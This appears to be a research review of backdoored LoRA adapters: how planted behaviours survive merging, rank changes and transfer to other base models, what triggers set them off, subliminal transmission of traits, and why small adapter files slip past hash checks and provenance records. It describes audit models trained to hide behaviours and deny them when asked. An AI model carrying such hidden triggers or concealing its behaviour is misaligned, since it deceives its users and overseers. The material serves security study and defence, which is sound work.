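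People may load a backdoored adapter alongside others, and the combination could weaken the backdoor. Liu and colleagues tested this as they had tested two harmless adapters, by adding the matrices before multiplying them. If adapter 1 is harmless and adapter 2 is backdoored, the product (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) again contains the original updates and the cross terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁. In B₁A₂, the backdoored adapter's measurements of the input control the harmless adapter's output, which may disturb the planted response when the trigger appears. In B₂A₁, the roles are reversed, so ordinary inputs could in principle produce traces of the planted behaviour.

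The brand backdoor survived when its adapter was combined with a clean one. With the backdoored mathematics adapter and a clean programming adapter, the brand name appeared in 80% of the relevant answers, down from 92.5% before they were combined. This pair scored 30.5% on mathematics and 19.8% on programming, lower than two clean adapters together (31.4% and 22.8%) but higher than no adapter. When the programming adapter was the backdoored one, the brand name's frequency fell more, from 85% to 55%.

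The paper's text gives 90% instead of 80% for this experiment, but its tables show that the 90% comes from another experiment, in which Liu and colleagues combined a clean mathematics adapter with one trained only on the backdoor. The mathematics score in that experiment was 29.9%. A harmless adapter can thus acquire a backdoor without further training.

In *LoRATK*, Liu and colleagues avoided the cross terms by placing B₁ and B₂ side by side and stacking A₁ on top of A₂. Multiplying these larger matrices gives exactly B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. They combined adapters that modified the same weight matrices in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and averaged the results over five choices of weight matrices and three backdoors.

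| Task | Score, clean adapter | Score, combined | Attack success, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions | 87.5% | 85.9% | 55.3% |
| Medical questions | 65.0% | 60.2% | 84.8% |
| Short programming problems | 43.7% | 18.6% | 96.4% |

Two adapters can evidently interfere even when their updates add up exactly. Both change the activations that later layers receive, and those layers respond to the total. The 80% and 55.3% figures come from experiments with different models and different backdoors, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the cross terms.

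The averages also combine very different success rates for individual backdoors. When adapters on the query and value matrices were combined with a common-sense adapter, the backdoor for answering harmful requests worked 100% of the time, the one for refusals 14.5% and the one for hostile answers 11%. Complying with harmful requests may survive better because it needs only a small change to the model, as the work on refusal directions suggests. The scoring may also have raised its success rate, because any answer without certain refusal phrases counted as a success, whereas the other two backdoors had to produce particular wording.

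Other ways of combining the adapters did less damage. The method with the highest average attack success reached 95.8% on common-sense questions, with a task score of 84.8%. On programming problems, it reached 99.6%, but its task score was 34.9%, about nine points below the clean adapter's. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, attack success averaged more than 96% on medical questions and programming. Liu and colleagues ran each experiment only once and caution against applying the results to other kinds of backdoor without testing them.

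### Rank and the strength of a backdoor

Lelle trained classifier adapters of three ranks for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, each with the same amount of poisoned data. (Poisoned data are the training examples that contain the trigger and teach the planted response.)

| Rank | Mean attack success | Accuracy on ordinary prompts | Backdoored adapters tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.8% | 96.3% | 3 |
| 16 | 100% | 95.7% | 1 |
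| 32 | 100% | 95.4% | 3 |

The rank-8 adapters did the advertised task as well as the others, but their backdoor worked only about half the time (51.7% to 55.0% across three runs). The rank-16 figure is less certain. The paper describes it as a result from several runs, but a note under the table explains that it combines one run with an extrapolation from runs with slightly less poisoned data. Those runs averaged up to 94%, so the backdoor still appears to work much more often at rank 16 than at rank 8.

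Limited capacity is unlikely to explain the difference, since a short trigger takes up a negligible part of even a rank-1 adapter's capacity. The rank-8 adapters may have learned the backdoor more slowly. Rank alone may not account for the difference either, because Lelle kept the constant a fixed, so halving the rank also doubled the factor a/r in the adapter equation.

Lelle's results do not show that rank 8 is a safe limit. Lelle tried only one amount of poisoned data at that rank, and more might have made the backdoor reliable. Even an attack that works half the time can do serious damage if the attacker can keep trying. Lelle tested no adapters below rank 8, so the lowest rank that can hold this backdoor is unknown.

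Lelle also trained new adapters for two other base models, all at rank 16. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned the backdoor from less data than the 1.5B model. An amount that gave 31% attack success on the 1.5B model gave 96% on the 7B model, with 97% accuracy on ordinary prompts. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, three adapters trained with the larger amount used in the rank series averaged 71% attack success, and one stayed at about 30%. The backdoor therefore works on more than one model, but its reliability varies between models and between training runs. Lelle did not repeat the rank series or the activation patching on either model.

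### What sets a backdoor off

A backdoor may respond to more than its intended trigger. In Lelle's main experiments, the trigger was a phrase citing one document in a numbered series of technical standards. Lelle tested what the adapter had learned to recognise by putting 42 phrases in front of prompt injections and recording how often each phrase led the model to label the injections harmless.

On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an adapter with a strong backdoor responded 96% of the time to citations of other documents in the same series, 17% of the time to citations of other standards in the same format, and 3% of the time to random phrases of rare words. The adapter had learned to recognise the series' name rather than the general form of a citation. This recognition developed as the backdoor grew stronger. With less poisoned data, the exact trigger worked 53% of the time and similar citations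 26%.

When trained on the same data, the two Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct adapters that learned the backdoor responded instead to the common word that began the trigger phrase. Phrases beginning with the same letters activated the backdoor 84 to 90% of the time, including a nonsensical phrase that had nothing to do with standards. Other phrases activated it 6 to 10% of the time. Lelle cannot explain why the two models responded to different parts of the same phrase.

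With a longer trigger made of common words, attack success on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct averaged 79.4% over three adapters. The backdoor depended on several words together. In one adapter, replacing a single word lowered success only from 82% to 78%, while writing the phrase in capitals lowered it to 42%. Unrelated phrases had almost no effect.

Ordinary benchmarks don't detect this spread because their prompts rarely begin with such phrases. The Llama adapters were about 95% accurate on prompts without the trigger, even though a very common opening word could set off two of them. An attacker may therefore not know exactly what activates the backdoor, and other people could set it off by accident.

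### From labels and brand names to complex behaviour

Studies of larger text-generating models show that adapters can also learn backdoors that affect whole answers by changing what a model is willing to do or how it argues. These effects are broader than switching a classifier between its two possible answers or inserting a brand name into a response. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) reports success rates of 85 to 89% for three kinds of backdoor attack.

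*LoRAScan* (2026) covers 75 backdoored adapters, made with five attacks on five models. On a DeepSeek model, the trigger worked 86% of the time for a backdoor that bypassed the model's safety training and 100% of the time for two others, one that produced negative answers and one that produced refusals. Quantisation, which reduces numerical precision, left all three rates almost unchanged, so at least some backdoors survive it, much as useful skills do.

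The most complex examples come from auditing research, in which researchers build models with known hidden behaviours and test whether investigators can find them. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 such models in *AuditBench*, covering 14 behaviours such as opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a particular country. The models don't disclose their behaviour when asked directly.

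Some of these behaviours resemble backdoors triggered by a subject or situation rather than a fixed phrase. They are harder to specify because the model has to recognise many different conversations in which the behaviour applies and answer suitably in each. An adapter has to store the denial as well as the behaviour.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) repeated AuditBench's training using adapters of rank 64 on every linear layer. The training had two stages, one to teach the behaviour and another to make it harder to discover. A rank-64 adapter covering every weight matrix of Llama-3.1-8B would have about 175 million parameters and take up 350 MB at two bytes each, which is much smaller than the base model but not tiny.

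The hidden behaviours are also less dependable than Lelle's strongest backdoors. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 AuditBench models built on Qwen3-14B, using prompts meant to bring out each model's hidden behaviour. Only seven showed the behaviour in more than half of their answers and clearly more often than ordinary Qwen3-14B. The other six may have learned their behaviours weakly, or the prompts may have failed to bring them out.

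The results of the small experiments apply only partly to larger models. They correctly suggested that an adapter can hide a behaviour without harming the model's ordinary performance, and *LoRATK* found the same reliance on feed-forward matrices in an 8-billion-weight model that writes full answers. But the rise from 52.8% to 100% between ranks 8 and 16 comes from one classifier with one trigger. There is no comparable measurement for the AuditBench behaviours, and the use of rank 64 does not show that they need it. Finding the minimum rank would require training the same behaviour at several lower ranks, then measuring how often it appears with and without its trigger and whether the model still denies it.

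## Whether an adapter works on a different base model

Most of the backdoor experiments ran each adapter on the base model it was trained on. People also load adapters on newer releases of that model and on versions that someone else has fine-tuned. How far a harmful adapter can spread depends on whether its behaviour persists on those models.

The simplest case is direct reuse, where someone loads the adapter unchanged on a model with the same matrix shapes.

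### Why matching shapes are not enough

An adapter depends on the layers around it, and another model's layers may produce different activations even where the shapes match. *GRAFT* (Dinh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for two related Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, the second of which also handles images. Training on images changed the second model's activations, so an adapter from the text model receives inputs unlike those it was trained on and no longer makes the correction it learned.

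The directions in two models are more likely to match if the models share pretraining. Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights and often changes them only slightly, so a feature's direction tends to stay similar. Drake and Eberstadt estimated the misalignment direction in the pretrained and chat versions of Qwen2.5-32B, and the two estimates had a cosine of about 0.80. Correcting for the general similarity of activations lowered the cosine to 0.31, so the match is real but modest. The direction also existed before chat training, since in the pretrained model it separated misaligned from aligned answers with a score of about 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

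Two separately pretrained models can do the same computation along entirely different directions. In an attention head, the model compares a query vector q with a key vector k by multiplying them, qᵀk. If R is a rotation, replacing the query matrix W_Q with RW_Q and the key matrix W_K with RW_K changes nothing in the result:

(Rq)ᵀ(Rk) = qᵀRᵀRk = qᵀk

The rotated model behaves exactly like the original, but an adapter trained on the original would push its queries in the wrong directions. Nothing obvious in pretraining favours one rotation over another, so two runs from different random starting weights can easily end up with different rotations.

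Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026), in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, turned this into an estimate of how similar two adapters for the same task should be. They treat each adapter's whole update as one long list of numbers and take the cosine between the lists. If the two models' orientations are random and independent, the average cosine is zero and its typical size is at most about

1/√(Ld)

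where d is the width of an attention head and L is the number of separate blocks, assuming that the update is spread evenly over them. With 12 layers, 12 heads and adapters on the query and value matrices, L is 12 × 12 × 2 = 288. For d = 64 this gives 0.0074, which is almost exactly a right angle. Two training runs on the same model, by contrast, begin with the same pull from the data, so their adapters tend to correlate. The weak point is the assumption of random orientations, which the symmetry allows but doesn't guarantee.

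The researchers added together adapters trained on different CLIP models, which relate images to text, and loaded the unmodified sum on each model. Average accuracy was nearly the same as when each model had only its own adapter, so the other models' adapters had little effect on it. An adapter may therefore do little on an unrelated model of the same shape. But one file can also serve several unrelated models, as long as someone has trained an adapter for each. Without compression, that file is as large as the separate adapters combined. The experiment doesn't show whether the same is true of language models.

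### From Llama-2 to Llama-2-chat

Liu and colleagues tested direct reuse on a harmful behaviour. They loaded their Llama-2-7B adapters, clean and backdoored, on Llama-2-chat without further training. A ratio that Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) use for video models in *DART* puts the results on a common scale:

retention = (new model with adapter − new model without it) / (old model with adapter − old model without it)

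A retention of 1 means the effect carried over in full, 0 means it disappeared, and a negative value means it reversed. For the backdoors in the table, "without" refers to using a clean adapter for the same task.

| Adapter and effect | Change on Llama-2 | Change on Llama-2-chat | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: test score | +2.6 | +2.2 | 0.88 |
| Mathematics: answers with the inserted name | +92.5 | +60 | 0.65 |
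| Mathematics: positivity about the politician | −44.4 | −21.2 | 0.48 |
| Programming: test score | +2.4 | −1.4 | −0.58 |
| Programming: answers with the inserted name | +85 | +15 | 0.18 |
| Programming: positivity about the politician | −43.3 | −13.8 | 0.32 |

The inserted brand name fell from 92.5% of answers to 60% with the mathematics adapter and from 85% to 15% with the programming adapter. The programming adapter's useful skill did not transfer. Its clean version lowered the chat model's score on short programming problems from 13.8% to 12.4%, so the whole adapter fitted the new model badly, not just the backdoor. Liu and colleagues describe the programming backdoors as effective across models, but a rate of 15% is weak support for that description.

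The mathematics adapter is the more worrying case because it still raised the score, which gives users a reason to keep it, and its backdoor worked more than half the time. Someone who tried the programming adapter on Llama-2-chat might notice the worse results and delete it.

A mismatch in directions may not be the only cause of the losses. Chat training also teaches a model to give relevant, balanced answers, which may make it less likely to insert an unrelated brand name or take a hostile tone, even if the adapter acts just as it did before. The experiment can't separate the two causes. It also covers only one pair of models, and the gains in skill are only two or three points, so the exact order of the retention figures means little. The evidence that backdoors can survive the move at all is much clearer.

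### Quantised copies and updated releases

A quantised copy of a model differs from the original only by rounding error, a much smaller change than the extensive training that separates Llama-2-chat from Llama-2, so an adapter should keep nearly all of its effect on the copy. The backdoors in *LoRAScan*, for instance, kept working under quantisation. People also train adapters directly on quantised models. Dinh and colleagues mention one method for this, QLoRA, which keeps the base model frozen at 4 bits per weight. For refusal-removing and misaligning adapters, the expectation is based on the small size of the rounding error rather than on comparable measurements.

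Old adapters are less predictable on updated releases of their base model. *ReLoRA* (2026) describes PortLLM, a method that attaches the old adapter unchanged to the updated model, and tests it on several updated versions of one base model. The results depended on the kind of update. If the new training alters the internal features that a task relies on, the old adapter can make the model worse at that task. *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (2025) tries to train adapters that will still work after an update. The aim is to spare people from retraining useful adapters, but the same training might also help a harmful adapter keep working through more updates.

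Some new base models cannot use an old adapter directly. *Heirloom* (2026) considers personal adapters on phones, such as a 35 MB rank-16 adapter for Qwen3-1.7B with 17.4 million parameters. In one upgrade, the new base model has fewer layers, and three quarters of them use a different form of attention with different matrices, so many of the old updates have no matching matrix. The new model also has a larger vocabulary and numbers its tokens differently.

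For refusals, the algebra of the rank-1 edit gives a prediction. The adapter that erases the refusal direction r̂ from a matrix W is BA = −r̂r̂ᵀW. On a related model, whose matrix is W + D, the output's component along r̂ becomes

r̂ᵀ(W + D − r̂r̂ᵀW)x = r̂ᵀDx

The adapter cancels the old weights' output along r̂ but leaves whatever the new training added. In a quantised copy, the remainder is rounding noise. In a chat model fine-tuned for some harmless purpose, the remainder should be small unless the fine-tuning affected refusals. Between a pretrained model and its chat version, D includes the safety training, so the remainder may contain much of what makes the model refuse.

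An adapter built this way for a chat model should therefore work on light fine-tunes of that model, but one built for the pretrained model may have little effect on the chat version. Both predictions assume that r̂ plays the same role in the two models. They apply to the calculated edit and may not hold for adapters trained on examples.

### What image and video models add

Distillation, which trains a smaller or faster model to imitate an existing one, produces another kind of related model. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues, 2025) tested adapters that taught the image generator SDXL to draw particular objects. The researchers copied each adapter into the most similar layers of SSD-1B, a smaller model distilled from SDXL, and scored how closely SSD-1B's pictures resembled the object. The score was 0.352 with no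 adapter, 0.475 with the copied one and 0.539 with an adapter trained on SSD-1B. Copying gave about two thirds of the benefit of training a new adapter.

Copying worked much worse in the video experiment in *DART*. Li and colleagues attached adapters made for a model that generates a video in 40 steps to a distilled version that needs four. Retention averaged −0.46 across six adapters, with a range of −1.27 to +0.34, so the adapters tended to push the videos away from the effect they were meant to produce.

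The researchers measured almost perfect alignment between the weights of the two video models. The alignment was about the same for all six adapters, so it did not predict which ones would work. Language models have nothing quite like the cut from 40 steps to four, so the poor retention may not carry over to them. The experiment is still a reason not to infer retention from a comparison of weights alone.

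### Moving a direction instead of an adapter

Drake and Eberstadt tested whether adding only the misalignment direction from one model to a related model can transfer emergent misalignment. They took the direction from one version of Qwen2.5-32B and added it to the activations of another version while that model answered the eight standard questions. The two versions shared their pretraining but not their later training. Directions from three training runs gave an average of 2.83% misaligned answers (±0.26), compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same length. A fourth run produced too few misaligned answers to compute a direction.

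In a larger test of one direction, 3.55% of 2,000 answers were misaligned, compared with 0.90% for a random direction and 0.55% for the unmodified model. For another control, a direction related to sentiment, 0.38% of 800 answers were misaligned. The misaligned answers were spread over all eight questions. The effect is small but fairly convincing, and about as large as that of the rank-32 insecure-code adapters.

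The recipient had to be a different model because the source could not express the behaviour. When Drake and Eberstadt steered the pretrained model along the direction, it mostly became incoherent. They conclude that a model can represent misalignment without being able to express it coherently.

Moving a direction is nonetheless weaker evidence than moving an adapter. The experiment adds the same vector for every input, so it doesn't test the role of A, which measures features of the input. A reused adapter would have to measure the right features in many matrices, using activations it wasn't trained on. The researchers could also choose the vector's strength, and they picked a value between those that had little effect and those that made the answers incoherent. An adapter's strength is normally already set. A constant vector also can't test whether a backdoor transfers, because a backdoor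 has to respond to a trigger.

Another of their experiments shows how different the two can be. They steered a 7-billion-weight model's activations towards misalignment during full fine-tuning on code, and the finished model was no more misaligned than one steered in a random direction. The transplant is evidence that the later layers of a related model still react similarly to the direction. A reused misaligning adapter would probably need that similarity, but it would also need more.

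### Conversion by aligning weight matrices

An adapter can be converted if direct reuse fails or the matrix shapes differ. Xia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-LoRA*, calculate a new adapter from the old one and the weights of the two base models, without training or data. They report that this takes 20 minutes on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory. The method applies four steps to each pair of matching matrices, W_s in the source model and W_t in the target.

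1. Write each matrix approximately as UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are the input directions to which the matrix responds most strongly, the columns of U are the output directions it produces, and Σ holds the strengths. Only the strongest directions stay.
2. Find the matrix P_U that brings the source's output directions as close as possible to the target's, by minimising the squared size of P_U U_s − U_t. Do the same for the input directions to get P_V.
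3. Compute the aligned directions Ũ = P_U U_s and Ṽ = P_V V_s.
4. Project the old update onto them: ΔW_t = Ũ(ŨᵀΔW_sṼ)Ṽᵀ.

The formulas do less than this description suggests. The columns of U_s are at right angles to one another, so step 2 has an exact solution, P_U = U_tU_sᵀ, and Ũ equals U_t. Step 4 then keeps the part of the old update that lies in the target's strongest directions and, as printed, requires W_s and W_t to be the same size, although the method is meant for models of different sizes.

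The formula U_t(U_sᵀΔW_sV_s)V_tᵀ would be closer to the stated aim. It describes the update in the source model's directions and rebuilds it from the target model's. This would pair the strongest direction in one model with the strongest in the other, the second with the second, and so on. If the models were pretrained separately, there is little reason to expect the paired directions to have the same meaning.

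Xia and colleagues tested conversion on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The table gives accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and on the common-sense test HellaSwag:

| Target model | ARC: no adapter | ARC: trained | ARC: converted | HellaSwag: no adapter | HellaSwag: trained | HellaSwag: converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68.4% | 70.8% | 70.7% | 56.6% | 60.9% | 56.7% |
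| Gemma-2-2B | 71.4% | 73.6% | 75.2% | 52.5% | 51.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.3% | 81.7% | 81.3% | 60.4% | 61.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 73.4% | 74.6% | 73.7% | 49.8% | 51.8% | 50.0% |

On ARC-Challenge, the converted adapters for Llama and Gemma did about as well as trained ones, or better. These were the only two of the 16 combinations of model and test in which a converted adapter raised the score by more than 1% of its starting value. Four scores did not change. The paper reports an average relative gain of 0.85% for converted adapters and 0.98% for trained ones, but the 16 results in its table average 0.67% and 1.32%.

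Comparing alignment with a cruder method, resizing the adapter's matrices, also gave mixed results. An adapter moved from Qwen2.5-1.5B to Llama-3.2-3B by resizing alone scored 68.2% on ARC-Challenge, slightly below the plain model. On an easier set of science questions, resizing scored 83.2% and alignment 83.3%.

Most of these results are consistent with the converted adapter doing almost nothing. This is partly because even a properly trained adapter improves scores on these tests only slightly. A backdoor would be a much better test of conversion, because its success rate is close to zero without the adapter and can exceed 90% with it.

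### Restricting or calibrating the converted update

*LoRA-X* (2025), the starting point for Xia and colleagues, makes adapters easier to convert by limiting what they can learn. During training, the adapter can only strengthen or weaken directions that the base model's matrices already use, much like the 13-parameter updates for mathematics. Projecting the update into the matching directions of a related model then produces the new adapter. In image generators, this preserved a visual style that an ordinary adapter lost in the same transfer. Because the restriction must apply throughout training, *LoRA-X* can't convert a harmful adapter that someone trained in the usual way.

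Farhadzadeh and colleagues removed this restriction with a method called ProLoRA. It splits an ordinary update into a part within the source model's main directions and a part outside them, then projects each into the corresponding directions of the target model. In the test with SDXL and SSD-1B, ProLoRA scored 0.501, up from 0.475 for plain copying. Conversion raised the retained share of the benefit from two thirds to about 80%. Most of the benefit came from the models' close relationship, which plain copying already exploits.

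Unlike the purely weight-based methods, *DART* also uses the target model's outputs to adjust the adapter. After aligning the weights, Li and colleagues split the adapter into rank-1 pieces and measured how each piece changed the target model's output on a few test inputs. They then adjusted the strength of each piece to bring the total effect closer to the original.

| Method | Average retention over six video adapters |
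|---|---|
| Direct reuse | −0.46 |
| Aligning the weights only | −0.53 |
| Adjusting the strengths only | −0.30 |
| Both | +0.13 |

Aligning the weights alone did not help, and CASA, another weight-only method, did even worse, at −0.61. Even the full method recovered only a small part of the original effect. These are video models, but the failure of weight alignment on such a closely related pair makes it harder to trust *Cross-LoRA*'s alignment between unrelated models.

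### Conversion through activations

Dinh and colleagues compare the models' activations instead of their weights. They run the same texts through both models and record the inputs to each matrix, X_S in the source and X_T in the target. A regression then finds the matrix T for which

X_T T ≈ X_S

so that T translates the target's activations into the source's terms. Building the translation into the adapter changes only A, which becomes ATᵀ, since A is the matrix that acts directly on the activations. The bridge depends only on the two models, so one calculation serves every adapter that anyone wants to move between them.

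In tests on ten text tasks, training the translated adapter on the new task usually gave better results than starting from a random adapter. The translated adapter still needs this training, and the scores afterwards don't measure how much of the old behaviour the translation carried over by itself. Someone with harmful training data would gain little from translation, because they could use the same data to train a new adapter from scratch.

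*Command-V* (2025) reports moving an adapter that strengthens refusals from a 3-billion-weight model to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The success rate of attacks on the 8B model fell from 36.9% to 20.4%. With an adapter trained directly on that model, the rate ended at 28.6%, after reaching 21.1% earlier in training. The method uses the two models' activations to derive converters between their layers, which takes about six seconds on a laptop once the activations are available.

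That is better evidence than *Cross-LoRA*'s that a behaviour can move between models, because the change is large. However, the method transfers ReFT adapters, which edit a model's activations instead of its weights, so the result may not hold for low-rank adapters. The transferred change was also protective, since it strengthened refusals. Small edits can both add and remove refusals within one model, so a harmful change could plausibly transfer too, but the 20.4% figure doesn't measure that.

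Researchers have tested adapter conversion on safety behaviour, but the main experiments in *Cross-LoRA*, *LoRA-X*, *ProLoRA*, *GRAFT* and *DART* cover question answering, classification, images or video. They give no figure for how well a backdoor or emergent misalignment survives conversion.

### Retraining on synthetic data

A slower method, Trans-LoRA, can work between any two models. As Dinh and colleagues describe it, the method starts from a few examples of the task, generates more like them, and filters out unconvincing ones. It then trains a new adapter on the target model, using the source model with its adapter loaded as the teacher. This copies behaviour instead of weights, so the models' matrix shapes and internal directions don't need to match. According to Xia and colleagues, the method works across model families but takes about as long as training the original adapter, and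 the synthetic examples may not represent the original data well.

Whether conversion preserves a harmful behaviour should depend on the behaviour. If the synthetic examples include dangerous requests and the teacher answers them, the new adapter can learn to answer them too. A backdoor is more likely to be lost, because the teacher shows it only when the trigger is present, and ordinary examples of the advertised task seldom contain the trigger. Someone who knew the trigger could add it to the examples, but someone who converted an infected adapter without knowing about the backdoor would probably remove it by accident.

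### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Subliminal learning may be an exception to that last expectation. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even though the output has nothing to do with the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves, say, cats, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers, then fine-tune a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student answers "cat" more often than before.

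In most known cases, the teacher and student share an origin. Nief and colleagues used copies of the same model for both. A shared origin would help to explain the effect. A love of cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher tends to produce, and those changes depend on the teacher's weights. A student with the same weights can match the numbers by acquiring the trait, but in an unrelated model the trait would go with different numbers. Nief and colleagues cite earlier work in which hiding the few digits where teacher and student differed removed the effect.

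In students trained on 10,000 lists each, the effect depended strongly on the adapter's rank. With wolves as the trait, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct named them in 8.9% of answers before training, and in 20.8% after training at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The best rank was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. Transfer never worked for dolphins or with Llama 3.1, and the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. Below rank 64, the strongest single direction of each trained update reproduced most of the effect, so what passes from teacher to student can fit in a rank-1 change to each matrix.

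The effect is also fragile. The rank-32 student that named wolves in 50.4% of its answers did so in only 12.9% when the researchers removed the system prompt it had seen in training. When they switched off the adapter only at the word "Qwen" in that prompt, the trait mostly disappeared. These results justify calling subliminal learning an artefact of adapters in open models. They don't explain why the effect is reliable in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

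*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a backdoor can pass from teacher to student in the same way as a harmless fondness for wolves. The teacher answered in French when a prompt contained a certain kind of first name. In one set-up, the student did so in 8.5% of its answers to prompts with such a name, and in 8.2% when the name was one it had not seen in training. It never answered in French without the trigger. The rate stayed at or below 1.0% with rank-8 adapters on all the attention and feed-forward matrices, and was 3.5% with rank-1 adapters. Transfer seems to weaken as the number of trained parameters grows, which is roughly the opposite of what Lelle found when training a backdoor directly.

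The trait a student model acquires may not exactly match its teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that similar traits share part of the signal. Early in training, students shift towards a group of related traits, and the effects become more specific later.

Subliminal learning matters for converting adapters because a method like Trans-LoRA also trains on a teacher's output, although subliminal learning does not itself carry an adapter to a new architecture. If the old and new base models are closely related, a trait of the old adapter might carry over even after every suspicious example is removed from the synthetic data. At the rates in *Beyond Owls*, though, a backdoor would usually be much weaker in the new adapter than in the old one.

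| How the models are related | Method | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised copy | Direct reuse | Rounding error is the only difference; attaching adapters to such copies is routine | Strong for adapters in general, thinner for harmful ones |
| Pretrained model and its chat version | Direct reuse | Inserted brand name fell from 92.5% to 60% and from 85% to 15% | Moderate: large effects, but one pair of models |
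| Updated release with the same layout | Direct reuse | Success depends on the kind of update | Moderate for useful tasks, weak for harmful behaviour |
| Distilled image or video model | Direct reuse | About two thirds of the benefit in images; average retention of −0.46 in video | Moderate for those models, weak for language models |
| Separately pretrained, same shapes | Direct reuse | Foreign adapters barely affected CLIP models | Moderate for image models, weak for language models |
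| Shared pretraining | Moving an activation direction | 2.83% misaligned answers, against 1.1% for random directions | Moderate for the direction, weak for adapters |
| Two Llama models of different sizes | Conversion through activations | Attack success fell from 36.9% to 20.4% | Moderate for adding refusals, weak for removing them |
| Different model families | Aligning weight matrices | Two clear gains in 16 comparisons | Weak |
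| Any two models | Retraining on synthetic data | Reported to work across families on useful tasks | Moderate for useful tasks, weak for backdoors |
| Same base model | Training on a teacher's unrelated output | Animal preferences up to 50% in one experiment; a backdoor at 8.5% | Moderate, but sensitive to rank and prompt |

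## How small size affects hiding, sharing and removal

Copying an adapter to another computer is much easier than making its behaviour work on another base model. Harmful adapters may be much harder to contain than harmful full-size models because their files are so small, but this depends on what is already on the receiving computer and which files people share.

### Copying times

A connection of 100 megabits a second carries 12.5 megabytes a second, since a byte is eight bits. Dividing a file's size by this speed gives the copying time:

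| File | Size | Copying time |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter for Llama-2-7B | 10 MB | 0.8 seconds |
| Rank-64 adapter for every weight matrix of Llama-3.1-8B | 350 MB | 28 seconds |
| Llama-2-7B, quantised to 4 bits per weight | 3.5 GB | 5 minutes |
| Llama-2-7B | 14 GB | 19 minutes |
| A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each | 2 TB | 44 hours |

The 10 MB adapter copies 1,400 times faster than its base model, but only a computer that already has the base model gets the full benefit. Any other computer has to fetch the 14 GB as well, so the adapter saves nothing. For n modified versions of a model, with a base model of size M and adapters of size A, the saving is

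size of n full copies / size of one base model and n adapters = nM / (M + nA)

A full copy of one fine-tuned version of a 14 GB model takes up about as much space as the base model plus a 10 MB adapter. For a hundred versions, full copies take up about 93 times as much space as one base model plus a hundred adapters. If the base model is already there, only the adapters add to the total, and full copies take up 1,400 times as much space for any number of versions.

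Even without this saving, downloading 14 GB takes under two minutes on a gigabit connection, and each computer needs to do it only once. An adapter's small size matters more when the base model is very large, when someone stores thousands of variants, or when something limits how much data can leave a computer.

### What a defender can miss

Operators can check a base model by comparing its hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, with that of the published version. Lelle therefore assumes that an attacker can't alter the base model. But this check doesn't cover an adapter loaded alongside the model. The stored matrix W still matches the published one, even though the running model uses W + (a/r)BA.

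Hashing the adapter as well helps only a little. A matching hash shows that the file is the one the uploader published, but not who trained it, on what data or for what purpose. Liu and colleagues warn that even a popular adapter may be unsafe, because nobody can directly verify whether someone has tampered with its weights, though statistical scans can give some warning. According to Lelle, users often merge an adapter and deploy the result after at most a quick check.

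When a server switches adapters between requests, a list of the models on disk doesn't show which adapter was active for a particular answer. To find out, an operator needs a log of every adapter file and when the server used it. *On the Scaling of PEFT*, a paper about running very large numbers of personal adapters, describes a system called MinT that manages each adapter's identity, revisions, provenance and evaluation.

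Merging leaves no separate file to find. The merged model has its own hash, which matches neither the base model nor the adapter. Someone who knows the base model can still subtract its weights:

W' − W = (a/r)BA

Subtracting the base model's weights W from the merged weights recovers the update, apart from rounding errors, and its low rank would suggest that an adapter had produced it. So merging mainly destroys the record of where a change came from, and the change itself is still in the weights. But the subtraction only works with the right base model, and people may not know which one that is. Quantising the merged model also makes the result less clear, because it rounds the weights further.

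Public records of where models come from are incomplete. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. They relied on metadata tags naming each model's parent, so a derivative without a tag looks unrelated to its base model. A third of the models had no model card, the page where uploaders describe the model. When a parent and its child both had cards, the child's was about half as long on average. About 30% of derivatives had cards containing phrases indicating that they were generated automatically.

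Files labelled as adapters can also contain ordinary malware. Ali (2026), in *Malicious ML Model Report*, describes a Hugging Face repository whose files had names typical of LoRA weights. Opening them ran commands that searched the computer for sensitive files and contacted outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged the repository as unsafe, but it was still publicly available when Ali reported it. The base model plays no part in this kind of attack. A file format that stores only numbers would prevent this attack, but not a backdoor trained into the weights.

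### How many adapters people share

Lelle estimates that public hubs host hundreds of thousands of adapters. An undated table, *hf derivatives monthly*, supports this estimate. It lists about 184,000 adapters for the models of four developers alone: 94,320 for Alibaba's Qwen models, 38,865 for Google's, 37,779 for those of Black Forest Labs (maker of the Flux image generators) and 13,225 for Meta's. The table covers adapters for any purpose, and most are presumably harmless. Its column for merged models contains only zeros, so it either omits them or counts them as something else.

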